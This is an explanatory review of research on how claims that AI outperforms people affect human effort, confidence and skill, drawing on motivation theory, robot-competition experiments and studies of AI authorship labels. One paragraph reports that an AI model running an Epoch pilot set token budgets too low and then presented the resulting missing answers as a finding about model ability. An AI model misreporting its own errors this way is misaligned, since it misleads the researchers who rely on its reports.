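# How public claims that AI is superior affect human motivation and skill

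## What is claimed, and what would show that it is true?

A superiority claim is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) is, or soon will be, better than people at some task or at thinking in general. Company executives, news outlets and officials often make such claims, and on many tasks they are right. Psychologists, economists and education researchers have begun to study whether people who hear these claims try less hard, learn less, lose skills or become worse at catching AI's mistakes. This research, much of it recent, draws on older work on motivation, social comparison (how people judge themselves against others) and deskilling (losing the ability to do something unaided).

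### Current claims and their accuracy

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made one of the broadest claims in June 2025, when he said on the company's podcast, "My kids will never be smarter than AI." Freedman (2025), in *OpenAI CEO says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’*, reported the remark and Altman's expectation that the children would not mind and would grow up "vastly more capable" than their parents' generation. A month later Altman told the comedian Theo Von that his own child would "probably not" go to college, according to Fortune (2025). Altman had doubts about college before ChatGPT existed, and in a 2013 blog post he described four unproductive years there as a risk.

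Claims about medicine are narrower and easier to check. In October 2026 Microsoft presented MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works through a case step by step and simulates a panel of clinical experts. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The evidence comes from a peer-reviewed study under controlled simulation conditions, in which the system also chose tests with lower estimated costs. This supports a claim about generalists and difficult simulated cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (IBTimes UK, 2026) extends the claim in its headline to "Real Doctors", a group that includes specialists and doctors treating live patients.

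Framing is the choice of what to stress when describing the same facts, and it varies a good deal in medical coverage of AI. Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) includes a milder line below its headline, predicting that AI won't take over healthcare soon and suggesting that it could do more to assist doctors. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) credits AI for diagnosis and doctors for weighing treatments. A medical student who reads only "beating" and one who reads only "assist" may disagree about whether diagnosis is worth learning.

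Claims that AI is superior are best supported in mathematics. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) lists competition-level mathematics among the tasks on which generative AI outperforms people, and newer models have improved since. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a mathematics index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

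A record on such an index ranks one AI system against others. At Astra's launch, OpenAI similarly compared the model's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, with that of its own earlier model (72.6% versus 65.7%). To find out whether AI is better than people, someone has to give both the same work and judge it by the same standard.

Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tested six models in November 2026 on tasks that its own employees do. None of the models met the standard that Epoch sets for those employees, including the two at the top of its general index of benchmark scores.

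*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure in an earlier round. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce, too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who had never run such an experiment might well have believed it. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the two best models in that round, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected such work from a person or sent it back for revision. Yet Epoch had to drop basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

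A claim that AI is superior can also be wrong when someone makes it and right some months later. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The newest models match or beat the professional on substantially more projects than their predecessors did. The timing matters for learners, because a premature claim could lead them to give up on work that still needs people.

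### From a claim to a lost skill

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the image collection ImageNet, said in an August 2026 podcast interview that the worst outcome would be that young people's "agency and human-level motivation of learning and living is taken away by tools" (Huberman Lab, *Using AI to Increase Your Intelligence & Enrich Humanity*). Li also worried about schools that deny students AI for fear of cheating. Separately, Li criticised AI's leaders for talking as if the technology will take away people's agency, and experts for talking down to the public. Li did not connect this criticism to the fear about tools, and whether such talk alone could do similar damage to learners is a further question.

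The hypothesis is that claims of AI superiority could weaken human oversight of AI through a chain of causes. A person hears such a claim and forms a belief about AI ("it will always be better at this") or about themselves ("I am not good enough to matter"). Because of that belief, they put in less effort and practice less, so they build less skill or lose some of what they had. They then become worse at overseeing AI, meaning at noticing and correcting its errors.

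Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail while the others hold. Someone may believe that AI is superior and still work as hard as before, because they enjoy the work or have an exam coming. Effort can fall without much loss of practice if a course fixes the number of hours. An experienced professional may keep a skill for years with very little practice, while a beginner who practises that little never acquires it, which is a different harm from deskilling.

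Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues (2024) that bears on the link from skill to oversight. The experiment gave entrepreneurs advice from AI. Business performance improved among the highly skilled and declined among the weaker ones. The two groups prompted the system in similar ways but followed different pieces of its advice. This supports the idea that people need skill of their own to use AI's output well, but it does not show that anyone lost such skill or that a claim about AI caused the loss.

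There are also other possible explanations for a chain of this kind. The 74's *Schools have a motivation problem. AI is making it impossible to ignore* (2026) treats low student motivation as a long-standing problem that AI has exposed. If that is right, teachers who see students giving up in 2026 are seeing an older problem, and toning down claims about AI would not bring the motivation back.

### Hearing, being outperformed and using

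Much of the confusion on this subject comes from treating three experiences as one: hearing a claim that AI is superior, being outperformed by AI, and using AI. Marta, a translation student, might have all three in one week. On Monday she reads that AI now translates better than professionals. On Tuesday her tutor shows the class her translation of a short story beside a machine's, and the class prefers the machine's. On Wednesday she has the machine write a first draft and corrects it.

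These exposures can affect Marta in different ways. The headline is about AI in general, not her own work, and her practice changes only if she decides to change it. She learns something about herself from the classroom comparison, in front of people whose opinion she cares about, and she may also learn by studying what the machine did better. The machine's draft directly replaces part of her practice, so she could become less fluent at finding words even if she thought poorly of AI and ignored every headline.

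For this reason, a study of one exposure cannot settle questions about the others. Suppose students who draft with AI for a term write worse unaided translations afterward. That would support Li's worry about tools, but it would not show whether headlines have any effect, because the lost practice is enough to explain the result without any change in belief. Likewise, even if a headline turned out to have no effect on effort, the tool might still erode the skill.

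The exposures can also influence one another. At a Stanford conference on learning in February 2026, a researcher described students who had used AI on a creative task and then lost access to it. On a follow-up task, they did much worse than students who had never had AI, had less fun, and began to believe that AI was more creative than they were (Stanford Accelerator for Learning, 2026). This belief arose after they had used the tool and lost it, without anyone having to announce that AI was superior. Claims could just as plausibly lead to use, since a person who hears that AI is better has a reason to start using it.

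An experiment could separate the effect of being told that AI is superior from the effect of using it by randomly assigning students to four groups. One group would read a claim that AI is superior, one would get an AI tool, one would get both and one would get neither. Comparing the groups would show the effect of the claim alone, the effect of the tool alone and whether the claim makes the tool's effect worse.

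### Motivation as expectancy times value

To predict what a claim might do to Marta's effort, it helps to have a model of effort. Expectancy-value theory, which the psychologist John Atkinson proposed in an early form in the 1950s and Jacquelynne Eccles and colleagues later applied to schoolchildren, holds that motivation depends on two judgements. Expectancy is the answer to "can I do it?" and value the answer to "is it worth doing?". In the simplest version the two multiply:

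motivation = expectancy × value

Suppose Marta's expectancy, her estimated chance of becoming a good translator, is 0.8, and the value she places on being one is 10, so her motivation to study is 8. Her motivation to spend the evening playing in a band is 6, so she studies. Then she reads the headline and concludes that few people will pay for human translation. Her expectancy is unchanged, but the value falls to 5, so her motivation to study falls to 4 and she goes to band practice. The tutor's comparison could instead lower her expectancy. If it falls to 0.5 and the value stays at 10, her motivation to study is 5, and she still chooses the band.

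The outcome is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Evidence of her own progress could restore Marta's expectancy, but it would do little for someone who doubts that the skill is useful. The example also shows that a belief can change without changing behaviour. If the headline had lowered the value only from 10 to 9, the product would have been 7.2, and Marta would have stayed at her desk.

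Expectancy is close to what the psychologist Albert Bandura named self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. Logically, a superiority claim has no bearing on that belief, since AI always being smarter than Altman's children is no reason to think that they cannot learn calculus. People may draw that conclusion anyway, and studies need to measure whether they do. Superiority claims threaten value more directly. TechSpot's *The "Godmother of AI" says the biggest AI risk in schools* (2026), a report of Li's interview, adds that many children wonder why they should learn something when AI can supply the answer at once. A child who wonders this may still be confident that they could learn it.

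In Eccles's version, value consists of enjoyment, importance to one's sense of self, usefulness, and the cost of the effort. A claim that AI is better threatens usefulness first. Marta might go on translating poems for pleasure after giving up on a career, or choose another degree, as some would-be computing students may now be doing.

AI can also raise the terms. Li recalled struggling with organic chemistry as a student, with too few office hours and no one to ask, and imagined asking an AI companion endless questions. Such a companion raises expectancy for a student who already wants to learn.

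### How researchers test the links

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people at random to receive the claim or not. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so if they later differ by more than luck would produce, the difference comes from the claim. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, which keeps them from searching through many results for a striking one.

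Nikolova and colleagues asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to judge slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, randomly labeled as written by a human professional or an AI system. The researchers then measured a belief, how meaningful the task seemed, and a form of effort, whether participants offered a slogan of their own. The participants did not use AI or compete with it, so the study comes close to isolating the effect of what people are told. But the labels did not describe either author as better, and a single survey session cannot measure changes in practice or skill.

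The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The AI label lowered the perceived meaning of the task by about 0.07, equivalent to about one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. If one person were chosen at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

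Surveys without random assignment are cheaper and much more common. A cross-sectional survey, which questions people at a single time, can show that students who think AI is superior also study less, but not which came first. Students who had already lost interest may be drawn to the claim because it suggests that effort is pointless. The same problem applies to a finding from Finland, cited by Nikolova and colleagues, that workers who used AI more reported slightly higher engagement with their work. Using AI may have made them more engaged, or people who were already engaged may be quicker to start using it.

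A claim with a medium effect on belief may have only a very small effect at the end of the chain, because the effects of the links multiply. Suppose a claim shifts a belief by half a standard deviation and each later link passes on half of the change it receives. Effort then falls by 0.25 standard deviations, practice by about 0.13, skill by 0.06 and oversight by 0.03. An experiment would need many thousands of participants to detect that effect on oversight. The calculation assumes one exposure and no feedback, but Marta will read such headlines for years, and if her skill slips, her expectancy may slip too and reduce her effort again. Only studies that follow the same people for months or years can measure a loss that builds up over time.

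## What happens when people are outperformed by a machine?

When Marta's class preferred the machine's translation of a short story to hers, she learned how her own work on a particular text compared with a machine's, which she could not have learned from a headline about AI. Psychologists have studied such comparisons between people since the 1950s, and their theories can predict either that losing to a machine would increase her effort or that it would reduce it. Fewer experiments have had people compete against robots or AI systems, or imagine losing to one, and most of these are recent.

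### Comparing oneself with someone better

Leon Festinger, the American psychologist who proposed social comparison theory in 1954, held that people have a drive to evaluate their abilities because mistakes about them can be painful and occasionally fatal. People use an objective test if there is one. But many abilities have none, and even a runner with a stopwatch needs to know other runners' times to judge their own, so people compare themselves with others. Festinger also held that people continually want to improve their abilities, and a slightly better rival gives them something to aim at.

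People compare themselves with others less as the gap in ability grows. Festinger's example was a beginner at chess, who does not judge their own game against those of recognised masters. The encyclopedia entry *Social Comparison Processes* uses the name "similarity hypothesis" for the idea that people compare themselves with someone close to their own level. If it holds for machines, people would hardly mind losing to a program that no human can beat, but might mind a good deal losing to one slightly better than they are.

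In Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model, from the 1980s, the effect of being outperformed depends on how close we are to the better performer and how much the ability matters to our idea of ourselves. Marta, for example, is a translator who does not play the piano. If her sister wins a piano competition, Marta feels proud. If her sister wins a translation prize, their closeness makes the comparison hurt. Marta can ease the hurt by seeing less of her sister, by deciding that translation never mattered much to her, or by translating better. Only the last is likely to lead to more practice.

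In 1997 Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda studied when stars inspire people and when they deflate them. In one experiment, accounting students read about an outstanding fourth-year student in their own programme. First-year students, who still had time to achieve as much, rated themselves more highly afterwards, but fourth-year students did not. Stars from unrelated occupations had no influence, although Lockwood's thesis *How Do People Respond to Role Models?* suggests that people can draw an analogy between their own situation and such a star's. *Testing the motivational effects of attainable role models* (Gartzia, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from four studies with 2,165 participants. Role models raised people's estimate of their chance of success, which expectancy-value theory calls expectancy, and through it their motivation, but only when the role models'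 success looked attainable.

Seeing someone do better usually doesn't inspire people. In 2018, Gerber, Wheeler and Suls pooled more than sixty years of research on how people compare themselves with others. They found that people usually think less of themselves after looking at someone better and more of themselves after looking at someone worse, a reaction called contrast. The opposite reaction, assimilation, is when people see themselves as more like the other person. It appeared mainly when they identified with that person, were uncertain about themselves or had been primed for it by the researchers.

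It is hard to identify with a machine that has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Contrast therefore predicts that Marta will rate her own translating lower after the classroom comparison, and she should find little inspiration in the machine because she cannot become like it. But the same distance could also mean that the comparison has no effect. Few runners feel slow because cars exist, and Marta may stop comparing herself to the machine if she thinks of it the way runners think of cars. Tesser's model is harder to apply because it is odd to speak of being close to a machine. A system in a distant laboratory is remote, but the one on Marta's own laptop, which helps her every day, may be close enough for her to take some pride in its work.

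People can also compare themselves with AI that is weaker than they are. Reich and a co-author found that work labelled as AI-made can make people more confident in their own creative ability.

### Doing better after losing

In two studies, Spatola and Normand (2021) led participants to believe that an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had. The first used a cognitive inhibition task, which tests how well people hold back an automatic response. The second, with about 76 participants in three groups, used Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. The groups in the second study scored alike in the first session. Those who believed the agent had beaten them then improved, as long as they felt neither discomfort towards the agent nor a threat to themselves.

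Earlier research on attention offers a possible explanation. Muller and Butera found that comparison with a better performer makes people focus on the central part of a task and notice less of what surrounds it, which should help on tests like these. But they attributed this focus to a threat to people's self-image, whereas in Spatola and Normand's data, threat was associated with losing the benefit. A little threat may sharpen attention and more may distract, but these studies are too small to settle the question.

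The role of threat also has weaker support than the improvement. The researchers chose who heard that the agent had won, but not who felt threatened by the news. People who felt threatened may have differed in other ways, such as having less confidence to begin with, so reassuring them would not necessarily have produced the improvement seen in the others.

### A contest with a robot arm

A real contest for money gave a different result. Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, sat 60 people, nearly all of them students, one at a time beside a robot arm. Person and robot each received strings of 20 letters, counted the Gs and put a block in a bin marked 3, 4 or 5. A correct answer earned a point, and a wrong one locked the person's submit button for ten seconds. There were ten rounds of two minutes, and the person could stop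 a round early. For each round the researchers drew at random a prize between $0.10 and $3.80 and a speed that would bring the robot between 5 and 45 points. The person then won the prize with probability

p = (person's points − robot's points + 50) / 100

Equal scores gave a 50% chance, and each extra point added one percentage point to it, however fast the robot was.

People scored lower against faster robots. Each additional point the robot scored lowered their score by 0.043 points, which comes to 1.7 points, or 8.4%, between the slowest robot and the fastest. A pattern this strong would arise by chance alone in about two of every thousand experiments. After every round, participants also rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were of doing the counting task well, and the researchers estimate that the fastest robot lowered this rating by about 0.9 compared with the slowest. The task never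 changed, and the drop was almost as large after the researchers adjusted for each person's score in the round.

Participants found faster robots more competent but less likable. The lower likability is a little unexpected under Festinger's theory, which holds that a wide gap in opinion should produce hostility but a wide gap in ability should not. But Festinger was describing people who are free to stop comparing themselves with others. These participants had money that depended on the gap, and a robotic voice read out their odds every five seconds.

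Not everyone slowed down. One participant wrote, "When I had the lowest chance of winning, I tried my hardest", and another did not see a rival: "it's just a counter going up at a steady rate." The researchers also noticed that people with higher self-efficacy on a general questionnaire felt they were better at the counting but scored lower on it. They called this result anecdotal.

### Why a strong rival makes a point worth less

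In this contest, someone who cares only about money and effort should work equally hard whatever the robot's speed. With a prize of $2, one more point is worth 2 cents against any robot. To explain why people might still work less against a fast one, Kshirsagar and colleagues used a model that the economists David Gill and Victoria Prowse had tested in 2009 in contests between two people. The model builds on Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's proposal that people judge a result partly by comparing it with what they had expected.

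Call the prize v. Someone who wins with probability p gets v and also a pleasant surprise worth (1 − p)v, which is larger the less likely the win was. Someone who loses gets nothing and suffers a disappointment of pv, larger the more likely the win was. Disappointments weigh more heavily than surprises of equal size, and the extra weight is the person's loss aversion, L. If L is 0.5, a disappointment counts one and a half times as much as an equal pleasant surprise. Averaging over winning and losing gives

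value of the lottery = pv − L · p(1 − p) · v

The second term is the price of uncertainty. It is greatest at even odds and vanishes when the result is certain either way. People with little chance of winning have little to be disappointed about, and if they work to improve their odds they give up some of that protection. The worth of one more unit of p is the slope of the formula:

v[1 − L(1 − 2p)]

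With L at 0.5 and even odds, the bracket equals 1, so a point in the $2 contest is worth the full 2 cents. A strong rival who cuts p to 0.2 reduces the bracket to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the point is worth 1.4 cents, 30% less. Someone who needs at least 1.7 cents to make the effort of earning a point will make it against an equal but not against the strong rival. Against a weak rival, with p = 0.8, the point is worth 2.6 cents.

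Because the prize, v, multiplies the whole expression, people should also work harder for larger prizes, and a fast robot should discourage them more when the prize is large. Kshirsagar and colleagues found that each extra dollar of prize money went with 0.31 more points, which could easily be chance, and that discouragement was no stronger in rounds with large prizes. Gill and Prowse had found both effects between human rivals. On average, their participants lost 0.045 points for each point the rival scored, nearly the same as the discouragement effect of the robot.

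The prize's lack of effect is a problem for the model, since people who do not care about the money should have no monetary loss to fear. Kshirsagar and colleagues suggested that participants may have cared about winning each lottery whatever it paid, perhaps because the voice kept reminding them of the odds and never of the prize. That would preserve the model's prediction about the robot's speed, but the researchers doubted that the revised model would apply to more than a handful of other situations. Money is often a weak motive in short laboratory tasks. In an earlier experiment by other economists, raising pay per unit tenfold increased effort by less than 10%.

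### When the robot's work pays the worker

The same group then changed the sign in the formula. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, ran the letter-counting task with 60 new participants and let the robot's points add to the person's chance of winning:

p = (person's points + robot's points) / 100

Each point the person scored was worth as much as before. But a faster robot now improved the person's odds, and the loss-aversion model predicts more effort when the odds are good. The table shows the change, in standard deviations, associated with a robot one standard deviation faster.

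| Effect of a faster robot on | Robot's points lower the person's chance | Robot's points raise the person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| The person's score | −0.11 | +0.04 (could be zero) |
| Rating of own competence | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| Liking for the robot | −0.23 | +0.34 |
| Rating of the robot's competence | +0.48 | +0.48 |

The discouragement disappeared, and the difference between the two schemes is larger than chance alone would usually produce. The evidence that a helpful robot encourages people is weaker, because the small gain in their scores may be noise. When Dreyfuss and colleagues combined the two experiments, the prize had a small positive effect of about a third of a point per dollar, but larger prizes still did not increase the robot's effect.

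The comparison also helps to separate loss aversion from a simpler explanation, that people might treat the robot's score as a target and give up when it is too high. If so, Dreyfuss and colleagues argue, a fast robot should discourage them under either scheme. The argument is good but incomplete, because a person whose pay rises with the robot's output has less reason to see its score as a target. The schemes were also tested in separate experiments rather than assigned at random. The first experiment took place in the summer of 2018, for a $10 fee plus winnings, and the second in the spring of 2019, for course credit plus winnings. The robot's speed did vary at random within each experiment, so the evidence for the effect of speed is stronger than the evidence for a difference between schemes.

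People rated their own competence a little lower beside a faster robot, even when its speed worked in their favour, but their scores did not fall. This case is useful for understanding how claims of AI superiority might lead to lost skill, because people thought less of their own ability while their effort stayed the same.

### Imagined defeats

Asbach and colleagues asked 797 participants to imagine that they had just done as well as or worse than a human or AI opponent in a poker tournament. Then they asked how willing the participants would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task. One of the researchers reports in *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, that participants preferred the AI to the human as a partner overall. But imagining a loss to the AI sharply lowered their trust in its goodwill, integrity and even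 competence.

That last result is the reverse of the robot arm finding, where faster robots earned higher ratings for competence. Participants in that study saw the robot working and rated it on the task it was doing. Poker involves a good deal of luck, and skill at it is poor evidence of ability in an unrelated job, so people who imagine losing have some room to decide that the AI is less capable than it seemed. The HIIG article attributes the loss of trust to envy and wounded self-esteem, and advises companies against constantly stressing that AI is superior. The advice may be sensible, but it goes beyond the experiment, in which people imagined a personal defeat and nobody made a public claim about AI.

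Imagining being outperformed at work lowers morale too. In five experiments with more than 2,500 participants in China and Canada, Zhao, Leonardelli and Zhang asked people to imagine getting lower performance ratings than robots. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Beaten by a bot?*, participants felt their jobs were more threatened, and this was accompanied by less commitment to the company and less job satisfaction. Making the robots look more human did not help. People who imagined losing to human colleagues also felt threatened by robots, apparently because a poor rating made them feel replaceable by anything. When the researchers described rewards for the human-robot team as a whole, attitudes to work no longer suffered, although participants still worried about losing their jobs. Similarly, changing the formula in the robot contest so that gains were shared removed the loss of effort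 but only part of the loss of confidence.

Imagining a bad rating is a poor substitute for getting one. People can report how they think they would feel, but neither team measured how hard anyone worked.

### Redefining what is human

In Tesser's model, people may protect themselves by deciding that an ability does not matter. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then at Stanford, looked for something similar in how people think about humans as a species, after noticing how defensively people talked about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players of the board game Go. They listed 20 human attributes, ten that people share with AI to some degree, such as using logic, and ten that the researchers considered distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour. About 800 people then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each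 attribute is to being human.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that people who read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes. The effect appeared again in another experiment, in which participants simply heard that AI was improving. The researchers had also expected people to give lower ratings to logic and other abilities that humans share with AI, but they did not.

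Participants in these experiments heard about AI but did not lose to it, so the results concern the first of Marta's three experiences. They still suggest how she might respond on Tuesday. If she reacts as these readers did, she might come to see a translator's feeling for people as more important without thinking any less of the skill that the machine has matched. In expectancy-value terms, the part of value that comes from her sense of who she is would remain. However, the researchers did not measure practice, and someone who rates an attribute as essential to humanity may not spend an evening practising it.

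### Students and co-workers in 2026

Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China and interviewed 20. Students who compared their abilities with AI's more often were more anxious about losing future jobs to it, but also more motivated to learn to use it. Anxiety was associated with a lower opinion of the profession's worth, and motivation with a higher one.

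The link between comparing themselves with AI and anxiety was stronger among students who saw AI as a hindrance. Seeing AI as a challenge did not detectably change the link between comparing and motivation to learn. In the interviews, students' reactions depended on the task and the standard they used to judge it. Because the link with anxiety comes from a survey, it may exist because anxious students compare themselves with AI more often. The survey also measured how much students compared themselves with AI, not whether they came out worse in the comparison.

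A student or employee may also be outperformed by a person who uses AI. *Inspired or entitled?* (Yi Wang, 2026) examined this in an online experiment with 240 full-time employees and a three-wave field study of 360 employees and their supervisors. When employees depended on each other's work, a colleague's success with AI led them to seek out the colleague's methods, and their own performance improved. When jobs were separate, the same success was associated with entitlement, the belief that one deserves equal rewards without equal results, and performance fell. Workers in the field study were not matched to jobs at random, but its results agree with the experiment's, which makes the finding more convincing than a survey alone would be. In both studies, employees were outperformed by a human colleague whose methods they could ask about, which they could not do with a robot arm.

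### What seems to decide the direction

Of the conditions that affect how people respond to a better machine, the best supported is who gains from its success. In the robot contests, a fast machine reduced people's effort when it lowered their chance of a prize, but not when it raised that chance. Yi Wang found a similar difference between colleagues who depend on each other and those who do not, and the results from imagined human-robot teams also support this. Employers and teachers can change who gains more easily than they can change how good AI is. For example, a strong machine would help Marta get a good grade if her tutor graded students on how much they improved the machine's translation, but it would keep her from getting one if the tutor graded her translation against the machine's.

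Whether people can attain some of what a better performer does probably matters too, but the evidence comes from comparisons among people. The robot contest could not test this, because people cannot learn to count letters faster by watching a robot arm move blocks. A translator, however, can study a word the machine chose and use it next time, even if she will never match the machine's speed. Similarly, professional Go players could not hope to beat the programs but could study their moves.

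Threat is the least certain of the conditions. In Spatola and Normand's studies, feeling threatened was associated with losing the benefit. Among the journalism students, comparing themselves with AI was more strongly associated with anxiety in those who saw AI as a hindrance. Both sets of researchers measured threat but did not manipulate it. An experiment that made a randomly chosen group of participants feel secure before losing to a machine would show whether threat causes the harm or only identifies people who would have reacted badly anyway.

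Festinger claimed that people stop comparing themselves with others when the gap in ability is wide. This has hardly been tested with machines, because the experiments require people to compare. Outside the laboratory, whether people can avoid the comparison depends on the situation. Someone writing for pleasure can close the window showing the machine's version, but a student whose tutor reads both versions aloud can't avoid hearing it.

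## Does a claim or label about AI change effort by itself?

People in the robot contests could see the machine scoring, whereas people reading a headline see only a claim. To measure the effect of a claim alone, researchers have to give everyone the same material and vary what they say about it. Three teams have done this with creative work, telling some people that an AI had made it and others that a person had. In one study the AI label reduced effort, in another it made people more eager to try, and in the third it made no difference to what they would pay or do.

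### What people think of the work

Nikolova and colleagues attributed their three slogans about drinking water either to AI-powered marketing software or to a marketing professional. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports eleven experiments with 6,801 people in the United States and Britain. Most participants saw a joke, a drawing, a poem, a short story or a captioned cartoon, and read that either an AI or another survey-taker on the same website had made it. Some of these labels were false, since the poem, for example, was by Robert Frost.

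In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. They gave it to 654 Americans, told half of them that ChatGPT had written it and let the others believe that Brown had.

In all three studies, the AI label lowered people's opinion of the work or its maker. Abel and Johnson's readers rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower overall, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. In Nikolova and colleagues' study, people rated the same slogans about 0.11 standard deviations lower and trusted the author's ability to write a good one 0.37 standard deviations less. In Reich and Teeny's experiments with creative work, participants rated the AI's talent 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations lower than the fellow survey taker's.

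An "AI" label is therefore a poor stand-in for a superiority claim. Many participants took it as a sign of weaker work, so the experiments are closer to tests of how people react to work by an inferior performer. To test a superiority claim, researchers would also have to tell participants that the AI is better.

### Offering something of one's own

Nikolova and colleagues did not predict whether the label would raise or lower effort. People might try harder because they felt that a machine's slogans needed a human touch, or try less because they felt that the creative part was finished and they weren't needed. At the end of the survey, the team invited participants to share a slogan of their own. All three researchers read the entries and counted those that at least two of them considered genuine slogans.

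About 26% of people offered one. The AI label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of it. (The team's own summary for a general audience, Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, calls this a 13% increase by mistake.)

Nearly all of the drop came from the Netherlands, where it was about 4.5 points. In the United States it was about half a point, which could easily be chance. These results don't show that the label discourages only the Dutch. The American estimate is very imprecise, so the true effect there could be a drop of six points or a rise of five, and chance would often produce a gap this large between the two countries.

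The label's effect on meaning seems too small to explain the missing slogans. Dutch participants who saw the human label also rated the task as less meaningful after doing it than before, by almost half a point on a seven-point scale. Averaged over both countries, the AI label added less than a tenth of a point to that decline. Nikolova and colleagues can't tell from their design whether people held back because they were thinking about job losses, because they felt less ownership of the task or for some other reason.

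Reich and Teeny got the opposite result on a similar question. They showed 400 people a short story about rain and asked whether they would like to write one themselves, using the same outline. Of those who thought another survey taker had written the story, 14.5% said yes, compared with 23.5% of those who thought an AI had. They attribute this to downward comparison, in which seeing a weaker performer's work makes people feel more able. For creative work, the AI label raised confidence by 0.24 to 0.67 standard deviations, with the smallest effect in one of the cartoon-caption experiments and the largest in this one.

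Participants who agreed to write could leave without writing anything, so their agreement showed only that they intended to. In another experiment, everyone wrote a caption for a cartoon of a mouse pointing a revolver at a cat. People who had first seen a caption labelled as an AI's found their own captions funnier than the other group found theirs. Three research assistants, who did not know which group each caption came from, saw no difference. The label therefore made people more confident and more inclined to volunteer, but Reich and Teeny did not show that it led them to create more or better work.

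### Working to reach the end of a story

To measure whether people would finish the story, Abel and Johnson stopped it halfway and asked each reader how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending. They also asked how many minutes, up to six, the reader would spend copying out text to see it. A random draw then set the required amount. Readers who had offered at least that much gave up the drawn amount rather than their own bid, so they gained nothing by bidding less than the ending was worth to them.

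Participants who saw the AI label and those who did not spent nearly the same time on the first half of the story. Their bids for its ending differed by 0.2 cents in money and about two seconds in work. The sample was large enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, an effect on the bids of more than 0.18 standard deviations. Over a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who did not, but bid about the same for its ending.

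Readers who saw the AI label were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a certain line, which suggests that they may have paid less attention even though they spent as long reading. This finding comes from one question about one story, but it is the only result in the three studies that resembles a measure of learning.

Nikolova and colleagues describe this experiment as finding that an AI label increases effort, the opposite of their own result. The increase comes from a later, narrower check on readers who had bid at least one minute of work to read the ending. They read it and then copied text for a minute. Those who had seen the AI label copied 19.4% more words, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty. Abel and Johnson wanted to know whether people disappointed by an AI story would respond by working less, and found that they did not.

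Readers who bid too little never reached the copying task, so the 19.4% gap applies only to people who were willing to work for the ending. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the people who continued from each group were alike. The two groups bid almost the same, so any difference between those who continued was probably small. But typing speed varies a good deal, and a few more fast typists in one group could explain part of the gap. Nikolova and colleagues raise the same concern about selection. The label did not change how much work people would agree to do, but those who did the work may have worked somewhat faster after an AI's story.

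### Why the results differ

| Study | Who the label named instead of AI | What counted as effort | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolova and colleagues | A marketing professional | Writing a slogan for a campaign | 3.4 points fewer people did |
| Reich and Teeny | Another survey taker | Agreeing to write a story | 9 points more people did |
| Abel and Johnson | A respected author | Paying or working to read an ending | No difference |

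The effect of an AI label depends partly on how people rank AI against themselves in a given field. Reich and Teeny gave some participants a factual paragraph about rain instead of the story. People rated AI and human authors as about equally good at writing facts, and the AI label no longer affected confidence. In two further experiments with 800 people each, the researchers described the maker of the work as having more or less emotional depth, or more or less authenticity. People were less confident when the maker was described as having more of these qualities, whether it was an AI or a human.

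These two experiments come closest in this research to testing a superiority claim. They suggest that hearing how good an AI is can lower people's confidence in their own ability. However, the descriptions did not say that the AI was better than people, and the comparison was with an AI described as shallow or inauthentic. The experiments also measured only confidence and did not measure people's work.

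Participants also gave these answers between June 2024 and February 2025. If people come to think that AI writes better stories than they can, the researchers' theory predicts that the label will lower their confidence instead of raising it.

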